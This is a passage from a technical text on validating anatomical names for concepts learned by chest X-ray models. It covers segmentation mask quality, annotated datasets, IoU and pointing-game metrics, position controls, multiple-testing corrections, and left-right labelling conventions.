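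3. Apply the same warp to the predicted mask, so that it lands on the reference film.
4. Calculate the Dice score between the warped mask and the trusted one.
5. Repeat this for the other reference films, and report the highest and the average score.

Suppose a predicted mask leaves out the bottom tenth of the right lung on a film that has no correct mask for comparison. If the alignment is good, the warped mask will also leave out about a tenth of the lung on the reference film. It then covers 0.9 of the trusted mask's area and nothing outside it, so the error lowers its Dice score from 1 to 2 × 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.95.

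RCA relies on good masks transferring well and bad ones transferring poorly, which can fail for unusual anatomy. In a patient with situs inversus, the organs are mirrored, so a correct mask might fit none of the reference films. Its low score could lead researchers to discard the film, even though such patients are especially useful for distinguishing a concept that tracks the liver from one that tracks the corner of the image. RCA also cannot detect a convention that the predicted and trusted masks share. If both leave out the lung behind the heart, the score will still be high.

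The usual cut-off is also lenient. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) followed the CheXmask team's recommendation to discard masks with an estimated Dice score below 0.7. A mask that lies entirely inside the true outline and covers a fraction f of it has a Dice score of 2f / (1 + f), which equals 0.7 when f is 0.54. So if the estimate is accurate, a mask could miss almost half of an organ and still pass. Of the 21,834 masks for their NIH test films, 21,564 (98.8%) passed, which shows that complete failures are rare but is weak evidence that the borders are in exactly the right place.

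Chapagai and colleagues ran HybridGNet themselves on films from CheXpert and the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR. They kept a mask if it contained a heart and two lungs, the lungs lay side by side, and they filled between 10% and 70% of the image. All 720 CheXpert masks and 2,999 of the 3,000 VinDr-CXR masks met these conditions, but the conditions again rule out only gross errors.

They also compared masks from their own runs of HybridGNet with the published CheXmask versions:

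| Collection | Films compared | Lung Dice | Heart Dice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CheXpert | 200 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| VinDr-CXR | 3,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| NIH | 300 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

These scores are higher than any that the physicians' corrections produced, but they come from comparing the model with itself. If HybridGNet places the top of the heart too low on a film, it will do so in both runs, and the two masks will still match. The comparison shows that Chapagai and colleagues prepared the images and ran the model correctly, but it does not measure how accurate the masks are.

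A more independent check compared the masks with radiologists' marks of disease. On average, 96% to 99% of each mark fell inside a chest region built from the masks. But the team built that region by joining the heart and lungs into one shape, filling the gaps between them and widening the result, so the check would not reveal a misplaced border between the heart and a lung.

### Boxes and words that locate disease

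Radiologists usually annotate findings, such as nodules, but not healthy structures, so their annotations can be used to test a concept called "pneumothorax" but not one called "liver".

VinDr-CXR contains 18,000 films from two hospitals in Hanoi, all annotated by radiologists. Five radiologists agreed on the labels and boxes for its 3,000 test films. The findings that Chapagai and colleagues studied had 1,660 boxes on 774 of the test films. A consensus depends less on one radiologist's habits, but the final boxes don't show how much the five disagreed. For CheXpert films, the CheXlocalize collection has outlines, which follow a lesion more closely than boxes do.

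The labels in PadChest, a collection of about 160,000 films from a Spanish hospital, include 104 anatomical locations taken from the radiologists' reports. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a neural network trained on their labels did the rest. A label such as "right lower lobe" has no coordinates, so it can support the name of a concept but cannot be laid over an activation map. Wu and colleagues note that PadChest lists findings and locations separately. If a report mentions a nodule and an effusion in different places, the labels do not record which finding was where.

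PadChest-GR, which Castro, Bustos and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds bounding boxes to 4,555 of these examinations. Radiologists drew the boxes for individual sentences that describe a finding, and many sentences have two sets of boxes from different radiologists. Researchers can therefore check whether a model disagrees with a radiologist more than two radiologists disagree with each other.

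MS-CXR also links boxes to words. Radiologists annotated its 1,162 pairs, each consisting of a phrase, such as "Large right-sided pneumothorax", and a box on a MIMIC-CXR film. The pairs cover eight findings, and researchers often treat the boxes as the correct answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026). Two board-certified radiologists, with six and eight years of experience, rated 15 randomly chosen boxes per finding. They could rate a box as accurate (it covers the main location of the finding), partial or inaccurate, or say they could not tell.

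| Finding | First radiologist: accurate | Second radiologist: accurate | Both: accurate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enlarged heart | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 |
| Pneumothorax | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 7 |
| Pneumonia | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 5 |
| Fluid around the lung | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 4 |
| Atelectasis | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 5 |
| Consolidation | 4 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 3 |
| Lung opacity | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 |
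| Oedema | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| All | 58 of 120 | 47 of 120 | 40 |

For 55 of the 120 boxes, neither radiologist rated the box as accurate. The two radiologists agreed moderately on which boxes were accurate, with a kappa of 0.58. Both accepted all 15 boxes marking an enlarged heart, probably because it is a single object with a fairly clear edge. Both accepted only 25 of the other 105 boxes.

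A box that was not rated accurate is not necessarily wrong, since "partial" covers boxes that miss part of a finding or include too much outside it. Oedema often affects both lungs, and MS-CXR may use several boxes for one finding, so a single box could easily look incomplete. Because each finding had an equal sample, 48% and 39% are not estimates for the whole dataset.

In the same study, two radiologists judged whether a finding was present on 100 films, all of which showed one. They saw each film intact in one session and with the box blacked out in another, in an order that varied from film to film. The second radiologist also rated the boxes for accuracy. Blacking out the box changed 38% of this radiologist's correct answers on intact films, and 62% on films whose box they rated accurate. For the other radiologist, who rated no boxes, the figures were 13% and 24%. The ratings therefore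 reflect how much of the evidence a box contains. But much of the evidence lay outside even the boxes rated accurate, so a concept that is active outside a box may still be responding to the disease.

### Masks projected from CT

RadGenome-Anatomy, which Ye and colleagues released in May 2026, uses CT studies to avoid outlining anatomy on flat X-ray images. It contains artificial front and side X-rays from each of 25,692 CT studies, with 10.8 million masks of 210 structures, including 93 parts of the skeleton and 42 abdominal structures. PAX-Ray++, an earlier dataset of the same kind, has 157 structures from 7,377 studies.

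A CT scan divides the body into small blocks called voxels. Segmentation models first assigned the voxels to structures, and people then reviewed and refined the result. Ye and colleagues projected each structure's voxels onto the film using the rule

A[i, k] = maxⱼ M[i, j, k],

where M is 1 for a voxel that belongs to the structure and 0 otherwise, and j runs along the ray from the front of the body to the back. A pixel is in the mask if its ray meets even one voxel of the structure.

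A mask and its artificial film are projected from the same scan with the same geometry, so the projection adds no mismatch between them, but any mistake in the three-dimensional labels carries over to the mask. The artificial films also differ from real ones. Their rays are parallel, whereas a real beam spreads out and makes the heart look larger. Patients also normally lie down for CT, which shifts the diaphragm. Gaggion and colleagues warn that differences in radiation and the contrast agents used in CT may also change how the artificial films look.

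Real films usually have no matching CT scan, so their masks have to be predicted by a model trained on the artificial films. Ye and colleagues compared 19 segmentation models on artificial films. The best average Dice score was 0.85 for the heart and its parts, 0.71 for the lungs and their parts, and 0.51 for abdominal structures. On 1,287 real examinations from MIMIC-CXR, measurements from predicted masks identified an enlarged heart with 96.4% accuracy when checked against the radiology reports. This supports the accuracy of the predicted heart and chest widths, but it does not test the rest of their outlines or any abdominal organ.

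### The liver

Most of these collections have no outline of the liver. CheXmask outlines only the lungs and heart, and the radiologists' boxes mark disease. Chest ImaGenome has boxes for the right half of the diaphragm and for the whole abdomen, but the doctors did not check the abdomen boxes on the gold-standard films, so their accuracy is unknown. Only RadGenome-Anatomy includes the liver, because its abdominal structures cover the organs of the upper abdomen.

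CT can supply this outline because it measures each voxel separately, while an X-ray film records only the total attenuation along each ray. Ye and colleagues convert a CT value V into an approximate attenuation of 1 + V/1000 and set negative results to zero. Typical CT values are about 60 for liver, 40 for other soft tissue and −800 for lung, which give attenuations of 1.06, 1.04 and 0.20.

A ray that crosses 10 cm of liver and 10 cm of other soft tissue has a sum of 10.6 + 10.4 = 21.0. Just below the liver's lower edge, a neighbouring ray crosses 20 cm of other soft tissue and has a sum of 20.8. The 1% difference is easily lost among the ribs and bowel gas. At the upper edge, 10 cm of lung replaces the liver, and the sum falls to 2.0 + 10.4 = 12.4. The film therefore shows a clear line at the top of the liver and often nothing at the bottom. On the CT scan, software or a person can follow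 the lower edge from slice to slice and project it onto the film.

A "correct" liver mask therefore marks every pixel whose ray crosses the liver. Near the top of the dome, a ray may cross 2 cm of liver and 15 cm of lung, and the pixel still counts fully as liver. The mask describes the patient's body, so a radiologist may not be able to trace the same outline on the film, and the film may not contain enough information to find it.

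Under this definition, a concept that responds to the visible part of the liver's shadow might cover only the upper half of the mask, and that mismatch would not be evidence against the concept's name. If a concept did follow the invisible lower edge, the model would probably be estimating the edge's position from other cues, such as the patient's build or the position of the diaphragm.

### Lung behind the heart

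Lung outlines differ in whether they include the part of the lung behind the heart. HybridGNet was trained on outlines from 2D X-rays, and these outlines usually leave that part out. RadGenome-Anatomy's masks include it, along with the part of the lung hidden below the top of the diaphragm.

Suppose a fifth of the left lung's projected area lies behind other structures. A perfect mask of the visible lung then covers 80 of the 100 units in a perfect mask of the whole projected lung. The two masks have an IoU of 0.80 and a Dice score of 160/180 = 0.89, although neither contains an error. They differ more than CheXmask's lung masks differ from the physicians' corrections. Those corrections presumably followed the same convention as the masks, so a high score in that check shows that the model traces the visible lung well, but not how much lung the mask omits.

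Hidden lung also differs from the lower edge of the liver because it can noticeably affect the film. Air behind the heart lets more X-rays through, and pneumonia there makes the heart's shadow paler. A radiologist can sometimes see this even when they can't outline the lung. The projected mask is the better reference for a concept that responds to such pneumonia, because a mask of the visible lung would place the activation in the heart. The visible mask is better for a concept that responds to the dark, clear part of the lung. Researchers need to choose the rule for which mask to use before seeing the scores, since otherwise they could pick whichever mask makes the concept look more accurate.

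## How a concept is matched to an anatomical structure

A researcher can calculate how well an activation map agrees with an anatomical mask of the same film. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual procedure for photographs, and *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues, 2021) applied it to chest films. A high agreement score is harder to interpret on chest films than on photographs because each organ appears in nearly the same place on every film.

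### Network Dissection

Network Dissection scores the units of a convolutional network, a type of network that scans an image with small filters. Each unit produces a coarse map with one activation per location. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the unit on every film in a collection, pool the activations from all locations, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the mask and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the concept region M.
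3. Compare M with the mask L of each labelled structure, adding up the pixels over many films: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
4. If the highest IoU exceeds 0.04, name the unit after that structure and count it as a detector.

Adding up the pixels across films before dividing gives more weight to films with large regions. Suppose the region and mask together cover 1,000 pixels on one film and overlap on 900 of them, while on another film they cover 100 pixels and don't overlap. The pooled IoU is 900/1,100 = 0.82, but the average of the two films' scores is 0.45.

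Bau and colleagues checked the automatic names by showing online workers the image patches that most activated each unit. For the interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of one network, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that people had written.

Khakzar and colleagues drew 14 concepts from boxes marking eight diseases in the NIH collection and outlines of diseases, parts of the lungs and devices in a COVID-19 collection. A network trained on CheXpert labels had 65 detectors for these concepts. A version that gave more weight to rare findings during training had 100, although its diagnoses were no more accurate. They also trained a network only to separate healthy from unhealthy films. Most of its detectors matched an enlarged heart or a widened mediastinum, but adding the extra weight also produced detectors for consolidation, pneumonia and atelectasis.

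The list of labels limits the possible names, as any fixed vocabulary does. None of the 14 concepts was the liver, for example. Bau and colleagues warn of the same limit, and their own labels also lacked words for position, such as "left" and "top", which matter on chest films.

### Overlap, containment and the pointing game

Suppose a film measures 112 × 112 pixels, or 12,544 in total. A concept region A has 2,000 pixels, the right lung B has 1,800, and they share 1,500. Then

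IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 1,500 / (2,000 + 1,800 − 1,500) ≈ 0.65

containment = |A ∩ B| / |A| = 1,500 / 2,000 = 0.75.

Containment is the share of the concept region that lies inside the structure. It suits a concept that covers only part of an organ, such as the top of a lung, but it doesn't penalise a name that is too broad. If the whole chest covers 7,000 pixels and includes all 2,000 pixels of A, matching A to the chest gives a containment of 1 but an IoU of only 2,000/7,000 = 0.29. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) demonstrates this with a unit that responds to cats and dogs. The names "animal" and "pet" score equally on containment, which the paper calls recall, but only "pet" gets a perfect IoU.

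The pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), uses only the pixel with the highest activation. A film counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside the structure:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses).

The original version of the pointing game also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the structure, because some of the maps were only seven cells across. The game needs no threshold, but it does not measure whether the concept covers the structure or just one spot inside it.

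IoU and containment both depend on the threshold. In the example, a higher threshold might shrink the concept region as follows:

| Concept region (pixels) | Shared with the lung (pixels) | IoU | Containment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,000 | 1,750 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 800 | 760 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 63 | 63 | 0.035 | 1.00 |

Containment rises as the region shrinks, while IoU peaks when the region and the lung are similar in size. Researchers who try several thresholds and report the best score will overstate the match, unless they choose the threshold on one set of films and measure the score on another.

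The size of the structure also affects the scores. IoU cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one, so a 2,000-pixel region that covers a 50-pixel nodule scores 0.025. Containment and the pointing game favour large structures because a random pixel is more likely to land in one. In this example, the chance is 14% for the right lung and 0.4% for the nodule.

### What a cut-off of 0.04 means

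*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples in the original paper reached an IoU of only 0.30. For large organs, however, the cut-off can be too strict. The threshold in Network Dissection keeps 0.5% of locations, or about 63 pixels per film in the example. Even if all 63 lie inside the right lung, the IoU is 63/1,800 = 0.035, which is below the cut-off, so the unit gets no name.

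If a structure fills a share s of every film, and the masks cover the same films used to set the threshold, the IoU is at most about 0.005/s, so no structure that fills more than an eighth of the film can pass. Khakzar and colleagues still found detectors for the left lung, which is possible if those units were more active on the films with lung outlines than on the other films.

Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Khakzar and colleagues also used the counts to compare models. The stable ranking is a good reason to trust the comparisons, but not the name given to any single unit.

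The choice of films can also inflate the score. Khakzar and colleagues counted pixels only in films that contained the concept. Suppose a unit, at a looser threshold, marks the same 600 pixels at the base of the right lung on each of 1,000 films. On 100 of these films, consolidation covers 600 pixels, 300 of which the unit marks. The IoU over those 100 films is 300/900 = 0.33. Over all 1,000 films it falls to 30,000/630,000 = 0.05, because the unit also marks 600 pixels on each of the 900 films without consolidation. Bau and colleagues included images that had any label of the same category, which would catch some of these false activations.

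### The fixed-position trap

The unit in this example always marks the same part of the film and does not detect consolidation. Radiographers position patients in much the same way each time, so a unit that responds only to position will match whichever organ is usually there.

Some networks have units that encode position. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes sparse features from DINOv2, a general image model on which RAD-DINO is based. Three features were active across the entire dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Others were active only in narrow areas. A "left" feature matches no particular object in everyday photographs, because objects can be anywhere, but on frontal chest films it would match the right lung.

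The researchers found these features by measuring how widely each one's activation was spread over the image, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation at position i. H is zero for a feature that is active at only one position and highest for one that is equally active everywhere. On chest films, a low value would not distinguish a feature that prefers a position from one that follows the heart, since the heart barely changes position. It could only identify features that need further tests.

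Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured how well a fixed prediction can localize abnormalities. They averaged the radiologists' annotations from their training and validation films into a single mask and used it for every test film. They compared this mask with eight saliency methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every pixel inside the annotation scores higher than every pixel outside it.

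| Prediction | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that scored significantly higher than the average mask for either disease. But it failed a random-weights check like the one Adebayo and colleagues used, so part of its score may not reflect what the network had learned. The average mask did well without using the test film, and organs vary less in position than pneumonia does. A concept's overlap with the heart or a lung is therefore weak evidence until researchers compare it with a fixed region.

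This baseline's score depends on the images. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on one collection of photographs and 27.7% on another. A hit rate of 70% would therefore barely beat the baseline on the first collection but far exceed it on the second.

### Controls for position

A simple control is to replace each film's activation map for the concept with the average over all films and recalculate the score. If the IoU with the right lung drops only from 0.65 to 0.63, the concept's position explains nearly all the match. An average organ mask, like the one Arun and colleagues used for disease, shows how well the best-placed fixed region could score.

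Researchers can also compare each concept region with masks from other patients. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes a similar method for models that predict where people look in a picture. The method compares where people looked in one image with where they looked in others, so a model that always predicts the centre scores 0.5, or chance.

Suppose two concepts each have an average IoU of 0.65 with the patient's own right lung. With other patients' lungs, the first scores 0.63 and the second 0.48. The second concept adapts to the individual patient much more than the first. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, researchers can shuffle the masks among the films B times and count the number of shuffles b that score at least as high as the true pairing:

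p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

The masks should be shuffled only among films with the same view. Otherwise, a concept whose region grows on AP films could appear to follow the heart, which looks larger on those films. Lungs are similar from one patient to the next, so the true pairing may score only slightly higher than the shuffled ones even when a concept does follow the lung. The test works better on patients with unusual anatomy, such as a very large heart or a raised diaphragm.

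Another control is to shift the image and check whether the concept follows the organ or is tied to a fixed position. Suppose the organ and the concept region are the same rectangle, 30 pixels wide and 60 high, and the researcher shifts the image 10 pixels sideways. If the concept region moves with the organ, the IoU stays at 1. If the region stays where it was, it shares only 20 × 60 = 1,200 pixels with the organ, out of 2,400 covered by either, so the IoU drops to 0.5. Small rotations can be used in the same way.

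Shifting the image leaves an empty strip at one edge, which could affect the network, so researchers should also check that the strip alone doesn't change the activation. A shift also moves the lung and the ribs in front of it together, so it can't show which of them activates the concept. Telling them apart requires patients in whom the two differ, for example because fluid fills part of the lung, or an intervention that changes only one of them.

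In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's vector space and left the images unchanged, so each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which shows that the original units matched concepts better than random mixtures did. Random mixtures and untrained networks would be useful comparisons for chest films too. Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods, and for two of them, maps from a network with random weights matched the pneumonia boxes better than maps from the trained network did.

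Overlap can also miss a real connection between a concept and a structure. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on an object but stop being active when the object is removed. One of these was among the most important features for recognising rabbits, although it was active only around the rabbit. A similar feature for the heart would have an IoU near zero with the heart mask. To detect its connection to the heart, researchers would have to cover the heart and measure whether the activation changes.

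### Testing many structures

Comparing a concept with more structures makes an accidental match more likely. If a concept matches none of RadGenome-Anatomy's 210 structures and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 10 structures will still appear to match.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/210 ≈ 0.00024. A shuffling test needs about 4,200 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. Holm's method, which Chapagai and colleagues used for their comparisons between hospitals, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/210, the next with 0.05/209, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

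Many anatomical masks overlap, such as those of a lung and its lobes, so their tests are not independent. Researchers can account for this by recording the highest score across all 210 structures in each shuffle. A concept's best match is convincing only if its score is higher than nearly all of these maximums.

Comparing all 49,152 features from *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* with 210 structures would take more than 10 million tests. A model with more features also has more chances to match something, as *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) points out for models of tissue images. That benchmark sorts each model's features into the same number of groups before comparing the models. A comparison between RAD-DINO's 768 neurons and its 49,152 sparse features would need a similar adjustment.

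The threshold for beating chance also has to be high enough. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* compared the organ-consistency score of each feature's top ten images with the scores of 100 random sets of ten images. A feature passed if its score was above the random sets' average. Roughly half of random sets would pass this test, so passing is weak evidence for any single feature. Requiring a feature to outscore 95 of the 100 random sets would be more convincing, but with thousands of features, hundreds would still pass by chance.

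### Radiologists as a benchmark

Most measurements of this kind on chest X-rays concern saliency maps for diseases, not learned concepts. CheXlocalize began in 2022 as a benchmark of seven saliency methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined the findings on CheXpert test X-rays, and three others outlined them separately to measure how well radiologists agree.

The best method was Grad-CAM, which combines the maps of a network's last units according to their influence on the diagnosis. Its average IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists', and its pointing-game hit rate was 29% lower. Grad-CAM could locate a finding poorly even when the network diagnosed it accurately. The network recognised support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM pointed to the device on only 36% of the films. Grad-CAM was less accurate on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape.

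For consolidation, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists', so the radiologists' scores are not an upper limit. This result suggests that radiologists draw the borders of consolidation quite differently from one another. For findings like this, a low IoU may reflect an unclear border rather than a poor explanation.

### Whether bottleneck concepts use the right region

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested whether bottleneck models predict each concept from the correct part of the image. They started with images of three playing cards. Each concept was a card, such as the four of clubs, so the correct region was certain. They used saliency maps to calculate how much of the evidence for a concept came from the correct card.

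When the cards appeared in varied combinations, most concepts drew 70% to 80% of their positive evidence from the correct card. A network trained without concept labels drew only about 30% to 40% from the correct card, close to the one third expected by chance. When concepts always appeared together, as the two, three and four of hearts did, the network could not learn from the labels which card was which, so it could predict all three concepts from the same pixels.

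Furby and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on CheXpert, with 13 findings as concepts, and compared saliency maps with the CheXlocalize outlines. The highest share of positive evidence inside the outlines was just under 40%. Models trained only on films with the most common combinations of findings used similar regions for every concept, as in the card experiment. With the full dataset, the maps differed between concepts, but the share inside the outlines was higher for only some concepts.

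Chest diseases often occur together, so this problem is likely to affect other bottleneck models too. The 40% is hard to interpret because it is not adjusted for the size of the outline. A map spread evenly over the film would place 30% of the evidence inside an outline that fills 30% of the film, so 40% is not much higher. For an outline that fills 5% of the film, 40% is eight times what an even spread would give. Some of the labels were also wrong, because Furby and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present and missing ones as absent.

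### Locating concepts at the level of organs

In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep its concepts separate from the start. Two radiologists defined 19 concepts, including the heart, the mediastinum, and various diseases and devices. A language model then split the reports of 203,602 examinations into passages about each concept. The image network has a separate component for each concept, which learns to select the image patches that match the relevant passages. The weights it gives the patches form a map for that concept, although the training data included no boxes or outlines.

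Drexel and colleagues tested these maps with the pointing game on CheXlocalize. The table lists their results for 518 × 518 pixel images. It also includes the human benchmark where they discuss it, and the AUROC for recognising the finding where they report it in the text.

| Finding | RadPRISM hit rate | Radiologists' hit rate | RadPRISM AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enlarged heart | 0.983 | 0.972 | – |
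| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.657 | 0.957 | – |
| Pneumothorax | 0.100 | – | 0.973 |

The score for an enlarged heart looks excellent, but it is also the one that pointing to a fixed position could most easily match. An enlarged heart covers a large area in a predictable place, so always pointing to the middle of the usual heart position might score nearly as well. The results for atelectasis are stronger evidence because it can occur in many parts of the lung. With smaller images, RadPRISM had a hit rate of 0.746 for atelectasis, compared with 0.172 for CARZero, an earlier model that also learned from reports.

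For pneumothorax, the model recognised the disease but rarely located it. Drexel and colleagues suggest that the line at the edge of the collapsed lung is too fine for the image resolution, and that the model relies on other signs, such as chest tubes. The hit rate is uncertain because few films showed a pneumothorax (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.3), but CARZero had a similar problem, with a hit rate of 0.182.

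The low score for enlarged cardiomediastinum may not be an error by the model. RadPRISM treats the heart and the mediastinum as separate concepts, while the CheXlocalize outlines combine them. According to Drexel and colleagues, the model correctly located the part of the mediastinum outside the heart and lost points because of this difference in definitions.

Six radiology residents, supervised by two board-certified radiologists, also reviewed 200 films. They judged 85% of the maps correct across all 19 concepts, but only 61% for pneumothorax. Their review is more flexible than the pointing game because they can accept a sensible location outside an outline. But it measures whether a map looks plausible, not whether it faithfully shows which parts of the image the model used.

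### Anatomical match and correct predictions

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heat map that fits the anatomy is a sign that the prediction is correct. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer, the type of network RAD-DINO uses, on NIH films. They then tested both on films from the NIH, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about one finding on one film. They measured the anatomical match by enrichment:

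E = (share of the heat map inside the chest region) / (share of the film that the region covers).

Enrichment (E) corrects for the size of the region. A heat map spread evenly over the film has an E of 1. If the chest fills half of the film and contains 80% of the heat map, E is 1.6.

On the CheXlocalize films that radiologists had also marked, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. The figure for the radiologists was 88.8%. The team then compared how well enrichment and the network's confidence separated true positives from false positives. The table gives the AUROC for the convolutional network.

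| Score | NIH | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011, and it made the convolutional network's detector worse on VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese dataset. On NIH films, predictions with higher enrichment were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, while on VinDr-CXR they were more likely to be correct. A detector tuned on NIH films therefore weighted enrichment in the wrong direction on VinDr-CXR. Within individual findings, enrichment was close to chance at separating correct predictions from wrong ones in both datasets, so much of the reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged.

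The way Grad-CAM works helps explain the weak result. In the convolutional network, the values of the full map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, add up to the diagnostic score apart from a constant. The map therefore shows where the evidence for a prediction is, but it uses the same evidence as the prediction. A confident false positive also has strong evidence, usually in the chest. The median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both true and false positives.

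Enrichment is also a coarse measure. Because the heart and lungs are joined into one region, a map centred on the heart gets full credit even if the network has predicted a pneumothorax. A mask of the structure where the disease occurs might better separate correct predictions from false ones, but Chapagai and colleagues tested only the combined region.

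## Left, right and the direction of view

A concept can overlap the left lung almost perfectly and still get the wrong name, because a frontal film shows the patient's left on the right of the screen. When a concept's name and the anatomical mask disagree about the side, there are four possible causes:

- The annotator named the side of the screen instead of the patient's side.
- Software mirrored the image, either in storage or while training the model.
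- The patient's organs are reversed.
- The concept has no side, so any side in its name is wrong.

How a team should handle a left-right mismatch depends on its cause. If an annotator named a structure by the side of the screen it appears on, the team can correct the name. If the image was mirrored, the team has to flip it back. If the patient's organs are reversed, the team should leave the film as it is.

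### Two annotators who see the same things

Suppose two annotators each name the same 40 concepts. Sixteen of the concepts have a side, eight on the patient's left and eight on the right. Annotator A writes the patient's side and annotator B writes the side of the screen. They give the other 24 concepts the same names, so they agree on 24 of 40, or 60%. Their answers for the 16 sided concepts look like this:

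| | B: left | B: right |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: left | 0 | 8 |
| A: right | 8 | 0 |

The observed agreement is 0 and chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1, the lowest possible value. Two annotators who guessed the side would have a kappa of about 0, so −1 is a sign that A and B see the same difference and name it in opposite ways.

When two annotators use opposite conventions for left and right, kappa reaches −1 only if the concepts are evenly split between the sides. With 12 concepts on one side and 4 on the other, kappa is −0.6. The problem is harder to spot if one annotator changes convention halfway through. The two might then agree on 8 of the 16 concepts, with a kappa of 0, as if they were guessing.

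A written convention prevents most confusion between left and right. It could read: "Left and right mean the patient's left and right. On a frontal film, the patient's left is on the right of the screen." It should also specify what to write when a concept covers both sides or has no side.

To check that annotators follow the convention, the team can include test films with a visible side marker, the letter L or R that radiographers place on a film. Each test film has one lung outlined, and the annotator says which lung it is. One film is not enough because a guess is right half the time, but someone who guesses on five films gets them all right only about 3% of the time. Spreading the test films through the task also helps catch an annotator who changes convention.

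If B names the wrong side on every test film, the team can swap "left" and "right" in B's names. In this example, agreement rises to 40 of 40. The team should decide this from the test films, not from whether the swap improves agreement. If both annotators had guessed the side of all 16 concepts, choosing whichever version of B's names gave higher agreement would raise average agreement from 50% to about 60%.

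Software can find the names that need swapping. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* describes earlier systems that searched radiology reports for "left" and "right" to catch mistakes, in one case followed by manual review. A manual check is needed here too, because "left" and "right" are sometimes part of an anatomical name. If B correctly called a bulge in the heart's border "enlarged left ventricle", an automatic swap would change the name to "enlarged right ventricle", which is the wrong chamber.

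### Concepts without a side

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* includes a feature for lines in the right jugular vein of patients with wires in the breastbone, and another for inverted radiographs. Only the jugular feature needs a side in its name.

Ten example films may not be enough to tell whether a concept is specific to one side. Suppose a feature responds to fluid around either lung. If each of its ten top films shows fluid on one randomly chosen side, the chance that at least seven show it on the same side is about one in three. An annotator might then write "right pleural effusion" for a feature that responds just as strongly to the left. Adding films with fluid only on the less common side would reveal the error.

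Names taken from reports can also lack a side. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) examined phrases from MS-CXR, the collection that links phrases to boxes on films. Some of them, such as "basilar atelectasis", mention the base of a lung but not which lung. RadGraph-XL, a program that extracts findings and locations from reports, also consistently missed the location in "left pneumothorax" and "right pneumothorax". A missing side in an extracted label can therefore mean that the radiologist left it out or that the software missed it.

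In *Instruction-Guided Lesion Segmentation for Chest X-rays with Automatically Generated Large-Scale Dataset*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025) treat phrases that don't name a side as meaning both sides. Their language model converts "lower lung" into both "right lung base" and "left lung base". Other software then looks for the lesion on the X-ray, and the team keeps only the locations where it finds one. Without this second step, the rule would assign a lesion in one lung to both. A team naming a model's concepts could avoid the problem by using separate labels for "both sides", "either side" and "side unknown".

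### Whether language models know left from right

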